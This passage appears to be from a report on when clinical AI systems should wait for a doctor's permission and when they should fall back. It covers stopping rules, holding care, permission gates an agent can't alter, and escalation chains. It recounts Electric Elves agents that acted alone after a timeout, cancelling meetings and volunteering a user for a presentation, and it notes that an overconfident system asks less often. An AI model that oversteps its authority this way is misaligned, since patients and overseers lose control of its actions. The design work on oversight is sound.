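This follows from the model by calculus. Let Q_H be the value of the clinician's decision and Q_F the value of the fallback. If the system plans to give up at minute T,

expected value = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_F − W(T)]

where f(t) is the probability density of the answer time and S(T) is the chance that nobody has answered by minute T. The integral covers the cases where an answer arrives in time, and the last term covers the rest. Differentiating with respect to T gives

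S(T) × [h(T) (Q_H − Q_F) − W′(T)]

because h is f divided by S. The expected value therefore keeps rising with T until the two sides of the rule are equal. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004) derived the same condition for telephone callers on hold, in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*. A caller should consider hanging up when the hazard rate equals the marginal cost of waiting divided by the value of the service.

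In an invented example, the clinician's decision is worth 20 units more than the fallback, on an agreed scale of patient benefit. After t minutes, the harm from waiting grows at 0.2t units per minute, which is 1 unit a minute after five minutes and 2 units a minute after ten. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, h is one divided by the mean answer time in minutes, and the system should stop waiting when 20 divided by that mean equals 0.2t.

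| Mean answer time | Best wait | Chance of an answer within it | Average net benefit of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 98% | 15.1 units |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 63% | 7.4 units |
| 40 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 6% | 0.6 units |

The slowest doctor gets the least time because each minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer. When a doctor takes 40 minutes on average, each minute brings a one-in-40 chance of a decision worth 20 units, for an average gain of half a unit. At 2.5 minutes, the penalty for waiting is already rising by half a unit per minute. If the system waited 40 minutes, the penalty would reach 160 units, eight times the value of the doctor's decision.

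Asking the slowest doctor and waiting 2.5 minutes brings an average benefit of 0.6 units (last column of the table), which might not justify interrupting the doctor. A very short best wait often means the system should have asked earlier or should be asking someone else.

### When the wait cost rises steadily

If each minute of waiting does the same harm, the system should instead either wait until the doctor answers or not wait at all. Suppose W′(t) is always 1 unit a minute and the doctor's decision is still worth 20 units more than the fallback. With a mean answer time of 10 minutes, each minute of waiting gains 2 units on average and does 1 unit of harm, so the system should wait. Both figures are the same after an hour of silence, so it should keep waiting. With a mean of 40 minutes, each minute gains half a unit on average and does 1 unit of harm, so the system shouldn't wait at all.

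The dividing line is a mean of 20 minutes. At 19 minutes the best window is unlimited, and at 21 it is zero. (Close to the line the choice makes little difference. At 19 minutes, waiting for ever is only one unit better on average than not waiting.)

Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, prove that a rational caller either hangs up at once or never does if the waiting cost is steady and the chance of service is constant or rising. Scerri and colleagues noticed half of this result. They say an agent that has handed a decision to a human should leave it there indefinitely if the waiting cost doesn't accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant.

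Few hospitals would accept a request that stays open forever while a patient gets worse. But a finite limit is justified only if the harm speeds up over time or an answer becomes less likely the longer the system waits without one.

### Which harms belong in the wait cost

W(t) should include only harm that moving to the fallback would stop. Suppose the patient with sepsis and heart failure is getting the standard infusion while the system waits, and will keep getting it if nobody answers. The extra fluid may well do harm, but closing the response window wouldn't prevent it, so W′(t) in the stopping rule is zero. The system may as well leave the request open while it tries to reach someone else.

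The rule becomes useful if the system has slowed the infusion to 400 mL an hour while it waits for an answer. Closing the window would then mean returning to the standard rate, and W(t) would measure the harm from too little blood flow to the organs during the wait.

Slowing the infusion is itself one of the actions that give the doctor more time to answer. Suppose the doctor whose mean answer time is 10 minutes has not answered by minute 10. The system could give up at that point. If it could instead reset the *rate* of harm to its starting level, it would face the same choice as at minute 0, which was worth 7.4 units. The action is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 7.4 units.

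Scerri and colleagues found that buying time is most valuable when the chance of a response is moderate. Extra time rarely helps if the person is very unlikely to respond, and it is hardly needed if they are about to respond anyway. They also show that the right number of postponements depends on the problem.

### Electric Elves

The model grew out of Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that ran around the clock at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. Ten researchers used the system heavily, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings.

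Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but while Friday waited for a reply, other people could be sitting in a meeting room without knowing what was happening.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked what the user wanted done, and asked whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the replies it built two decision trees, which are branching sets of questions, one to choose the action and one to decide whether to ask the user. In situations where Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted their time.

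The researchers then added a fixed time limit, so Friday acted alone if the user didn't respond within five minutes. This was an improvement, but it led to some dramatic failures once the system was running continuously. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Tambe's agent volunteered him for an unwanted presentation because it had generalised too far from a few examples and then run out of time. It also cancelled a meeting with the division director, again after generalising too far.

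Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. This failure came from a rule the agent had learned, not from the time limit. The agent applied the rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else, and each delay seemed minor by itself.

The model explains why the five-minute limit worked in some situations and failed in others. H(5)A does well when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's is worth ten times as much. Answer times also varied, from an average of about five minutes for a dialog box on a user's workstation to an hour on a handheld device and two days for a decision about whether to give a presentation. If the chance of an answer is constant over time, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, about 63% of users would answer within five minutes at a workstation,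 8% on a handheld device, and 0.2% when the question was about a presentation, so for presentations the limit was barely different from not asking.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision trees with a planner called a Markov decision process. It lists the situations that can arise (2,800 for each meeting), the chance of moving from one to another, and the value of each outcome, then computes the best action in every situation. Depending on where the user was, Friday might ask, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still had not answered. The penalty for postponing depended on the size of the meeting and the length of the delay, and the planner effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

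They also used the simpler model to estimate the expected value of each strategy:

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once (A) | Ask and wait for ever (H) | Ask, wait a limited time, then act (HA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
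| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 |

The figures for waiting for ever are absurd because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. When the penalty grows faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks, rare, extremely long waits account for most of the average penalty. Scerri and colleagues chose exponential growth partly to simplify the mathematics. The comparison between the other two columns is more believable. Asking first more than doubled the expected value when the user was in the office, but added nothing when the meeting was large and the user was away.

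After the change, the agents never repeated any of the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were typically ones like asking a user a few minutes too early. Some users also adapted to the software, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and delayed the meeting. This is the builders' own account of about ten people in one research group, with no comparison group. A wrongly cancelled meeting is also a mild harm.

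Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) look back on the project in *Electric Elves*. They designed it to study coordination between software agents and did not expect that deciding when an agent should act alone would become a separate research problem.

### Fixed and variable time limits

A fixed limit works when the inputs to the model stay about the same from one decision to the next. The Electric Elves agents also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Because the meetings were alike and the pattern of bids was fairly consistent, Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner for this task with three lines of code that always followed the HA strategy. In three past auctions, the planner had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. The code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

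A fixed limit does much worse when answer times vary. In the example with a gain of 20 units, suppose the hospital gives all three doctors ten minutes. For the doctor who takes five minutes on average, the average benefit of asking falls only slightly, from 15.1 units to 14.3. For the ten-minute doctor, it stays at 7.4 units. For the 40-minute doctor, it falls from 0.6 units to minus 4.1, which means the patient would be better off on average if the system went straight to the fallback.

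Hospitals could keep fixed time limits but set them separately for each narrow class of request. A weekday dose query to the ward pharmacist should have a different limit from a fluid request to a night doctor covering four wards. A designer could calculate the limits in advance and store them in a table, so the system would not need to run a planner at the bedside.

More complicated strategies sometimes work better. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, each with a different answer time and decision quality. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to ask the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, the agent did best to give that person a short time to answer and then act. Between those extremes, many of the best strategies passed the decision from one person to another or acted to gain more time. About 70% of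 the best strategies involved more than one transfer of control.

They also found that as the average response time rose, the Electric Elves planner kept asking users in about the same number of situations until, at a certain point, the number dropped sharply. If a hospital's average response time at night were close to such a point, a small error in measuring it could determine whether the system asked at all.

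### Planning up to a deadline

The Electric Elves planner divided time into steps. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) point out that a planner using coarse steps can miss a critical opportunity near a deadline, while very fine steps create more situations than it can handle quickly. They used a method that treats time as continuous, so the best action can change at any instant.

The best policy for six simulated fire engines and a human commander depended partly on how much time remained before the deadline. The commander took about 3 seconds to make a decision, and the agents took about half a second. If the commander had control and more than 3.6 seconds remained, the best plan was to let the commander decide. With less time, the best plan was to hand the decision to the agents, even though they made worse decisions on average.

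This limit depends on how much time is left, whereas H(5)A depends on how long the agent has already waited. A clinical system needs to track both. If the harm from waiting is small until a deadline and then jumps, the stopping rule allows the system to wait almost until the deadline. But if a nurse needs ten minutes to set up the fallback, the response window should close at least ten minutes before the deadline.

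Schurr and colleagues also dropped the assumption, made by Scerri and colleagues in Electric Elves, that any answer a user gave was correct. In the fire simulation, the human and the agents could disagree, and the agents could spend time trying to settle the disagreement. When the human disagreed with a decision the agents had made, and settling a disagreement took 9 seconds on average (standard deviation 5), trying to settle it was worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. In a set of simulated fires, this approach saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision, though its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to settle. The human was also simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real commanders would respond.

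Doctors will also sometimes reply with a question, such as which heart scan the request is based on. A response window with time for only one message would expire before the doctor could get an answer and decide. It would make sense to extend the window when a doctor asks a question, if the deadline allows.

### How much a wrong estimate costs

A hospital would struggle to quantify the harm of waiting and how much better a doctor's decision would be than guideline care.

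Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that the best time to give up depends only on the harm of waiting divided by the benefit of an answer, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A hospital could therefore avoid putting a value on harm directly and instead ask a panel of its clinicians how long they would wait before giving the standard fluid if a doctor had a one-in-ten chance of replying in the next minute. The clinicians would understand this question, though their answer might be wrong. If they chose ten minutes, they would be treating a minute's delay at that point as doing a tenth as much harm as the doctor's decision would do good.

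In the worked example, the best wait is the gain divided by 0.2 times the mean answer time. An error in any of these inputs changes the wait in proportion. The table shows what happens when the system uses the wrong wait for the doctor whose true mean answer time is 10 minutes.

| Wait used | An error that would produce it | Average net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 minutes | Gain estimated at 5 units (true figure 20) | 3.9 units |
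| 5 minutes | Wait cost estimated at twice its true rate | 6.1 units |
| 10 minutes | None | 7.4 units |
| 20 minutes | Mean answer time estimated at 5 minutes (true figure 10) | 5.4 units |
| 40 minutes | Gain estimated at 80 units (true figure 20) | 1.5 units |
| No limit | | 0 units |

A waiting window that is half or twice the best length still keeps about three-quarters of the benefit or more. Beyond that, the losses grow quickly, and waiting too long is worse than giving up too early by the same factor, because the harm from waiting accelerates. When the estimates are poor, it would be sensible to set the window somewhat shorter than the formula gives.

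This reassurance applies only if the designer is right about how the harm from waiting grows over time. The same request could have a ten-minute limit if the harm accelerates, either no limit or no wait at all if it grows at a steady rate, and a limit set by the deadline if it jumps at one. The growth pattern is often in dispute, as the conflicting studies of sepsis antibiotics showed. A designer might do better to calculate the limit for each plausible pattern and see how much the limits differ than to refine the numbers for a single pattern.

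### When silence means that nobody is there

The worked example assumes a constant chance of an answer, but in the Nantong figures on critical laboratory results, the chance fell over time. Alerts still open after 96 seconds had about an 11% chance of being acknowledged in each further minute, up to minute 15. Alerts still open at minute 15 had about a 4% chance per minute for the rest of the first hour.

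A designer who used the Nantong median of 35 seconds and assumed a constant rate would get a best wait of almost two hours in the worked example. With the falling rate, it is about 11 minutes. (Both figures are for acknowledgements, not decisions.)

One likely reason for the falling rate is that some messages reach nobody. Mandelbaum and Shimkin include this possibility in their model of callers on hold, where each caller has some chance of being in a "fault state" in which no one will ever answer, and cannot tell. They mention an early study by Palm of telephone exchanges around Stockholm, where callers who had misdialled fairly often got no ringing tone and could have waited for ever.

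The longer a request goes unanswered, the more the caller should suspect a fault. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the request has reached a doctor, who answers in five minutes on average, and a 10% chance that it has reached nobody. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance that a doctor has it falls to 55%, and after 20 minutes it falls to 14%. With a steady wait cost of 1 unit a minute and a gain of 20, the best wait is about 16 minutes, whereas it would be unlimited if a fault were impossible. With the accelerating wait cost, the same 10% chance of a fault cuts the best wait from 20 minutes to about ten and a half.

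A hospital could therefore gain a lot from knowing whether a message has arrived. If the software can confirm that the doctor has opened the request, that rules out the fault, and the 20-minute wait applies again. If delivery fails or the doctor's phone is off, the system should stop waiting immediately.

The stopping rule can end the wait too soon if the chance of an answer rises later. Suppose the only doctor is in theatre for another 30 minutes and will then answer in five minutes on average. The chance of an answer in the next minute is zero, so the system would stop waiting at once. But if each minute of waiting loses 0.1 units, waiting for the doctor loses about 3.5 units on average and gains 20. Shimkin and Mandelbaum call it "myopic" to stop as soon as the expected value begins to fall, and they show that a better stopping time may come later. A system with access to the theatre schedule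 should compare all the possible stopping times, which is easy for a computer.

The length of the response window can change how quickly doctors answer. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision in isolation, but in the call-centre models, callers who are willing to wait longer make the queue longer for everyone else. If a hospital lengthened all its response windows and left old requests in the doctor's queue, it could slow down the answers. It would need to measure answer times again after each change to the windows.

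### How much is the doctor's decision worth?

The remaining input is the difference in value between the doctor's decision and the fallback. If the fallback is guideline care, waiting for a refusal gains nothing, because the patient gets the guideline treatment either way. The expected gain is therefore the chance of approval multiplied by the benefit of an approved departure. A gain of 20 units could mean that the doctor approves 40% of requests and each approval is worth 50 units. If the doctor approved only 20%, the gain would be 10 units, and the best wait for the ten-minute doctor would fall from ten minutes to five.

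A hospital can count approvals, but it has to rely heavily on the system's own estimate of how much each approved departure benefits the patient. If the system overestimates the benefit of the departures it proposes, it will keep patients waiting too long for permission.

Overconfidence instead shortens the wait if the hospital has authorised the system to use its own plan as the fallback, as Friday did. The systems that most need a doctor's opinion could therefore wait the least time for it. Suppose the doctor's decision is worth 100 units and the system's is worth 80, but the system rates its own at 95. This overestimate of less than a fifth cuts the apparent gain from waiting from 20 units to 5, and the wait from ten minutes to two and a half. If the system rated its decision above 100, it wouldn't ask.

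Electric Elves let users forbid particular actions or situations, which partly protected them against bad estimates. Scerri and colleagues added this feature because users wanted more control. Some users banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required their agents to ask them in certain circumstances. The planner gave these bans priority over expected value. When it could avoid a forbidden situation, it also ruled out any earlier action that might lead to one.

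When Scerri and colleagues combined all ten of the users' constraints, they eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the planner. The planner still had to choose among the remaining actions. A hospital could similarly ban unauthorised departures, regardless of any estimate, and use a stopping rule only to choose how long to wait. A bad estimate could then still harm the patient by making the wait too long or too short, but it couldn't allow the system to depart from the protocol.

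## What should the system do while it waits?

Treatment continues while a request is open, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will be. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, a guide to using AI in healthcare, calls the system's behaviour in this period its "transfer state". The system can carry on with its task, hold its output steady, or return to the last output known to be safe. The guide also tells designers to limit how long the transfer state can last. A system waiting for permission can also take a small, reversible step or gather information that might settle the question.

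### Continuing, freezing and stopping

Continuing guideline treatment needs no new permission and is what the staff expect. It works well when a few hours' delay does little harm, as with a dose change for ordinary hypertension, but badly when the guideline's next step is the one the system has asked to change. For example, if the system has asked to replace the protocol's antibiotic because the record mentions a severe allergy, giving that antibiotic while it waits exposes the patient to the risk the request was meant to prevent.

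Freezing a treatment means keeping it at its current rate or dose. This is safest when the effect doesn't build up and the patient's needs are stable. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, has a very short half-life, so a steady infusion has a fairly steady effect for a while. But fluid accumulates. For the patient with sepsis and heart failure, freezing the infusion at 800 mL an hour is the same as following the protocol.

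Stopping can be more dangerous than either. Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, studied 764 switches from a nearly empty syringe to a full one in a French intensive care unit. The pumps switched automatically and kept the intended dose the same, but mean blood pressure still changed by more than 25% within half an hour of 114 switches (15%).

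Nearly three-quarters of those changes were rises. They followed 51% of switches to a syringe with a different concentration, but only 9% of switches to one with the same concentration, probably because drug left in the tubing briefly went in at the wrong dose. None of the changes led directly to a cardiac arrest, and the study was too small to show whether they affected survival. But these were brief disturbances in an infusion that staff meant to continue. Switching norepinephrine off until a doctor replied would be a much bigger disturbance, so the system can't default to "off" for every treatment.

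### A small step that keeps both answers open

Slowing the sepsis patient's infusion at minute 10 leaves more time to approve the smaller volume. But if the rate is too low and the request is refused, the patient can't catch up to 2.4 litres.

Suppose the fastest rate the hospital would accept is 1,200 mL an hour. (This limit is invented, as are the times and volumes for this patient.) Each holding rate then gives two deadlines.

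| Rate from minute 10 | Last moment to limit the total to 1.2 litres | Last moment from which 2.4 litres is still achievable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 mL an hour | Minute 90 | No deadline |
| 600 mL an hour | Minute 117 | Minute 123 |
| 400 mL an hour | Minute 170 | Minute 95 |
| Stopped | No deadline | Minute 67 |

Slowing to 400 mL an hour extends the time in which either answer can still be carried out in full by only five minutes. Slowing to 600 mL an hour keeps both answers possible until minute 117, which is 27 minutes longer than at the standard rate. Stopping the fluid is the worst option by this measure. However, the table covers only volume, and a doctor might reject all the slower rates because of the harm from poor blood flow.

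A small step can itself depart from the protocol. If the protocol specifies only a total for the first three hours, the system can run the infusion at 600 mL an hour and catch up later. If it specifies 800 mL an hour, the system needs permission to slow down. A hospital could address this with a standing order that allows a specified holding rate for a limited time.

Liu and Liu distinguish between whether an action can be reversed and whether the patient's care can still be put right. An action that is easy to undo can still reduce the recovery margin if nobody can detect its effects or is available to reassess the patient in time. Slowing an infusion, for example, is a safe temporary step only if something is checking the patient's blood pressure.

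### Gathering information

The system can often use the wait to find out more. For the sepsis patient, a bedside heart scan might show that the heart has recovered, and the system could then drop its request. If the scan shows that the heart is as weak as the old record suggests, the doctor can decide faster.

Running a test is usually the least risky form of holding care, provided the system sends the request first and doesn't spend lead time on the test. A test does harm if it takes a nurse away from a sicker patient or requires moving an unstable patient. It isn't worth doing if the result will arrive after the deadline or if the doctor would give the same answer whatever the result.

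### Authority contraction and graceful degradation

When a case crosses the reauthorisation boundary, the system would lose some of its permissions until a clinician reviewed it. Liu and Liu call this authority contraction. A routine question about a dose need not trigger it. They distinguish four permission states: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only, and human control. The system doesn't have to pass through them in order, and a critical trigger could suspend all consequential actions at once.

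An "execution gate" would check each consequential action against the current permissions before the action took effect. The agent would be unable to change its permissions or the thresholds that restrict them.

Graceful degradation is an engineering term for keeping essential functions when a system loses others. In Liu and Liu's proposal, an agent with reduced authority would keep monitoring the patient, tracking unfinished tasks, recording enough for someone to reconstruct the case, and calling for help. Designers would have to test that these functions survive the failure that caused the agent to lose authority. For the sepsis patient, the system might lose permission to start another drug or change the fluid plan, but it would keep running the infusion at the holding rate and checking blood pressure.

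Restricting what the system may do while it waits could deprive patients of useful care when no clinician is available in time. Liu and Liu therefore want hospitals to compare each restriction with the care the patient would realistically get instead.

### The warfarin case

Liu and Liu use an illustrative case to show how these mechanisms would fit together. A patient takes warfarin because of earlier clots in the veins. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests of their INR (international normalised ratio), which measures how slowly the blood clots. This patient's results have been stable, but the next test is due while the patient is travelling.

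An AI agent handles the problem under a protocol clinicians have approved. It postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in the right range, and closes the task of contacting the patient. Each step is defensible if the patient qualifies for a postponement and monitoring continues. But the closed task may have contained the only reminder about the test, the postponed test may be no one's responsibility, and the patient may assume from the old result that all is well now.

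Liu and Liu would prevent this with an obligation ledger, a list of outstanding tasks, each with its deadline and the person responsible. The entry for the blood test would also name a place for the test and a second way to reach the patient. Closing the contact task would not close this entry. It would stay open until a clinician had reviewed a result that matched the patient and arranged any follow-up, or until someone with authority had cancelled the test and recorded why.

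In the example, the agent then fails to reach the patient. As the last INR gets older, a supervisory program outside the agent's own planning checks how much time is left before the deadline. If a test would take two days to arrange, perform and review, for instance, the program might act three days before the deadline. Because no plan for the test has been confirmed by then, it reduces the agent's authority.

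The agent can still try to contact the patient, track the task and make recommendations. It can't postpone the test again or change the dose. Nobody tells the patient to stop taking warfarin, because restricting the agent doesn't require changing the treatment.

The system then sends the case to the anticoagulation service, showing the last verified INR and dose with the time of each. If the service doesn't accept the case within a set time, the system sends it to a backup service. The ledger entry stays open even after a clinician has taken over and accepted responsibility for the test.

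The clinician reassesses the patient, arranges a test or urgent care, reviews the result and writes a new plan. The agent gets its authority back only if the clinician explicitly restores it. Liu and Liu use this sequence to illustrate their proposal. It is not a validated protocol or a report of a real case.

### What closed-loop devices do after a fault

A closed-loop device measures something in the body, such as blood sugar, and adjusts a treatment in response. Manufacturers of these devices already have to plan for moments when the automatic control can't continue. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), defines a fallback mode as the one a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. Fallback mode is closer to holding care than to what a system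 does after a request has gone unanswered, because the device enters it as soon as the fault occurs.

In the agency's example, a sensor comes loose from a patient who is receiving a drug. The device alerts the user and continues the drug at a preset level. It shows how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. The mode must not interfere with a clinician taking over. If the mode depends on someone's response, the manufacturer should allow for that person's reaction time and verify that users can do what the mode requires of them.

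Returning to automatic control is also risky because the system may have no record of treatment given by hand in the meantime. FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter that treatment. If a nurse gave the sepsis patient 200 mL of fluid and the system had no record of it, the system could exceed the limit by 200 mL.

The guidance also describes how automatic control can hide a patient's deterioration. If a device keeps blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug, the pressure alarm never sounds and the staff may not notice that the patient is getting sicker. A system that adjusts treatment while it waits should therefore report rising doses as well as the patient's readings.

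*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) is a trial protocol for people with type 1 diabetes in which a smartphone calculates a new insulin rate every ten minutes and sends it to a pump. If glucose readings stop, the pump returns to a preprogrammed rate, based on the patient's previous settings, within 30 minutes, a delay that would be much too long for norepinephrine.

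The pump has a second protection, which stops insulin when glucose is low. It works even if the phone is out of range, but it needs sensor readings. The two protections therefore cover different failures. The publication is a plan for a trial, so it describes the design but not how well it works.

Controllers for vasopressors, the class of drugs that includes norepinephrine, have to react faster. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) divides these controllers' failures into problems with sensors, algorithms and connections between devices. One early system had to be interrupted in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the blood pressure cuff. A controller can bridge a very short gap in readings by assuming the last one still holds. Over a longer gap this becomes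 hazardous, because the old reading makes an unstable patient look stable.

Some controllers adjust the dose according to how far the pressure has been off target and for how long. If they keep adding up that error while readings are missing or the pump is at its limit, they can overshoot when normal control resumes. A system waiting for permission could make a similar mistake. If it held the sepsis patient's infusion at 600 mL an hour until minute 150 and then received a refusal, it would have to give more than 1,700 mL an hour to reach 2.4 litres by the end of the third hour. It should ask for a new plan instead of speeding up the infusion to catch up.

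Connection failures can leave a pump following an outdated command. Felippe and colleagues recommend that devices regularly signal to each other that they are still working and acknowledge every command, and that there be set conditions for manual takeover. They also recommend simpler, more conservative control when data are poor. In one comparison, a controller that reacted to trends in blood pressure had a median error of 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the simpler version it was meant to improve on.

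### Sending each device a list of future modes

A device can also receive instructions in advance for what to do if it loses contact. *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2010) develops a scheme for this, using laser surgery in the airway as its example. A laser can start a fire if the ventilator is supplying concentrated oxygen, so the oxygen must be off for at least half a second before the laser fires. But the patient can't go without oxygen for long.

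A central computer, the supervisor, sends each device a list of modes every 200 milliseconds, with one mode for the present cycle and one for each of the next several. If the next list doesn't arrive, the device moves to the next mode on its old list. The last entry is a fail-safe mode, and the device stays there until contact returns. If the list covers ten future cycles, a device that loses contact reaches its fail-safe mode after two seconds.

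The fail-safe modes are "laser off" and "oxygen on". The laser must be off before the oxygen returns, so the supervisor builds lists in which the laser always reaches its fail-safe mode first. One device may also receive a new list while the other is still following an old one. Suppose the surgeon has finished with the laser and the supervisor sends out new lists, but only the ventilator's arrives. Oxygen would start to flow while the laser could still fire. To prevent this, a safety filter checks the possible combinations of old and new lists and holds back the ventilator's new list until the laser has confirmed its own.

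In a nine-hour test of a prototype, the devices entered fail-safe mode once, after 11 messages in a row were lost. Only 0.24% of all messages were lost, so 11 consecutive losses would almost never happen if losses were independent. Lost messages come in bursts. Similarly, a request that has already gone unanswered for a while is more likely to stay unanswered.

A hospital could write a similar list for holding care. The sepsis system might run the infusion at 600 mL an hour for the first hour of waiting, then return to the standard rate while it tries to reach someone else. But Kim and colleagues require the final set of modes to be safe *whatever the patient's condition*, and no fluid rate meets that requirement for this patient. They note that a procedure without such a mode needs a dedicated person to watch the patient and the devices continuously. For the sepsis patient, each entry on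 the list would need its own blood pressure limits and someone to respond if the patient's pressure crossed them.

The analogy is also weak because lost data and an unanswered request are different failures. When data stop arriving, the system can no longer monitor the patient, but a nurse may be at the bedside and able to check. When a doctor doesn't answer, the system can still monitor the patient, so it can keep adjusting treatment within its limits and update its request. A preset rate makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would ignore useful information. If both happen at once, the most urgent task is to get someone to the bedside.

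### Who gets the request next

The escalation chain should contain people who can authorise the departure. A nurse can watch the patient more closely in the meantime but usually can't give permission. The next person should also be unlikely to be busy for the same reason as the first. If the ward doctor is assisting the consultant in theatre, passing the request from one to the other won't get an answer any sooner.

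At the holding rate of 600 mL an hour, the sepsis patient's request has to take effect by minute 117. Suppose the system can change the rate by itself, but a nurse needs 10 minutes to set a new total and the doctor needs 15 minutes to decide. Someone then has to open the request by minute 92. The system could send it to the ward doctor at minute 10, a more senior doctor at minute 15, the consultant at minute 25 and the intensive care team at minute 40. Even the intensive care team would have 52 minutes to open it.

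The first gap can be short because most people who are going to respond do so quickly. In the Nantong data on laboratory results, staff would have acknowledged roughly five in six alerts within five minutes. After the system passes the request on, the first doctor should still be able to answer it, since they may be about to do so. Once someone opens the request, the system should pause the chain and start a second timer for the decision. Without that timer, a doctor who opens the request and then gets called away could block it indefinitely.

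Using a separate channel can matter more than adding people. Suppose each of three doctors has an 80% chance of responding to a message that reaches them, but the messaging system is down 5% of the time. The chance that nobody responds is 5.8%. Adding a fourth doctor on the same system reduces it only to 5.2%. Keeping three doctors but contacting the third by a telephone line that doesn't depend on that system reduces it to 1.8%. Liu and Liu likewise want backup routes outside the failed workflow and want hospitals to test what happens when shared infrastructure fails. They also say escalation should not depend entirely on the agent.

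While the chain runs, the original clinical service remains responsible and the system's permissions stay restricted. If the patient deteriorates critically, the system should skip the chain and use the hospital's urgent-care pathway. Liu and Liu acknowledge that when several institutions share a patient's care, there may be no identifiable clinician to put on the list.

### Duplicate, late and conflicting answers

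A chain that leaves earlier requests open will sometimes produce two answers. Two approvals of the same total limit, such as 1.2 litres, are harmless, but two that each authorise an *extra* 500 mL are dangerous because the patient could get an extra litre. The system should attach each approval to a numbered request that it can carry out only once. When someone answers, it should tell everyone else it asked that the request is closed.

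In *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, Zhao and Yang (2017) extend the mode-list scheme by giving each command a round number and a timestamp. A device rejects any command that isn't for the current round. A clinical system could handle late answers by numbering each version of a request in the same way. If blood pressure collapsed at minute 50 and the system sent a new version, an approval of the old version would no longer count.

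Zhao and Yang also use several supervisor computers, and a device acts only when enough of them send matching commands. With four supervisors, two must match, which protects against one faulty machine. Requiring agreement works less well with doctors, because two competent doctors can disagree about the sepsis patient without either being at fault, and requiring two approvals for every request would double the work.

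If one doctor approves 1.2 litres at minute 40 and another refuses at minute 42, the system could show each doctor the other's answer and ask a named senior clinician to decide, keeping the infusion at its holding rate to give them time. Accepting the first answer would be quicker, but the outcome might depend on which doctor saw the request first.

Zhao and Yang argue that no network can guarantee that two linked commands will arrive together, so the supervisor should confirm one before sending the other. If a doctor approves replacing one blood pressure drug with another, the system shouldn't stop the old drug until it has confirmed that the new one is running.

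### What the request should say

Liu and Liu base their handover on I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. A request could use the same structure.

| Part of I-PASS | The sepsis patient's request at minute 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Sepsis with low blood pressure. Answer needed by minute 107. |
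| Patient summary | 80 kg. Severe heart failure on a scan from two years ago. 130 mL of fluid so far. |
| Action list | Doctor to choose a total of 1.2 or 2.4 litres. Nurse to check breathing every 15 minutes. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | Infusion slowed from 800 to 600 mL an hour. If blood pressure falls below a stated level, the system will return to 800 and call the urgent-care team. |
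| Synthesis by the receiver | Doctor selects a volume and confirms the diagnosis it rests on. |

Liu and Liu would add to the request the reason the system's authority has narrowed and any weakened safeguards, such as a missing reminder. The system should also state what will happen if nobody answers, because a doctor who knows that the patient will get the standard fluid can judge how urgently to reply.

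The request should also include the case against the departure. For this patient, it should mention the studies in which people with heart failure did worse when they got less than the standard volume. If the system presents only its own reasons, a tired doctor is more likely to agree.

In the last part of I-PASS, the receiver repeats the main points so that the other person can catch misunderstandings. This is the hardest part to fit into a quick request, because typing a summary would slow every answer. Choosing between two volumes takes a doctor only a moment longer than tapping "yes", and it at least shows that the doctor has seen the options. A full takeover needs a more thorough check, because the doctor also becomes responsible for the remaining tasks.

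### Updating and withdrawing a request

Some figures in a request change predictably, such as the volume of fluid given and the time left. The system can update these on the screen without sending another alert. It should send a new version only when something happens that could change the answer, such as a fall in blood pressure, a new scan result or a second diagnosis.

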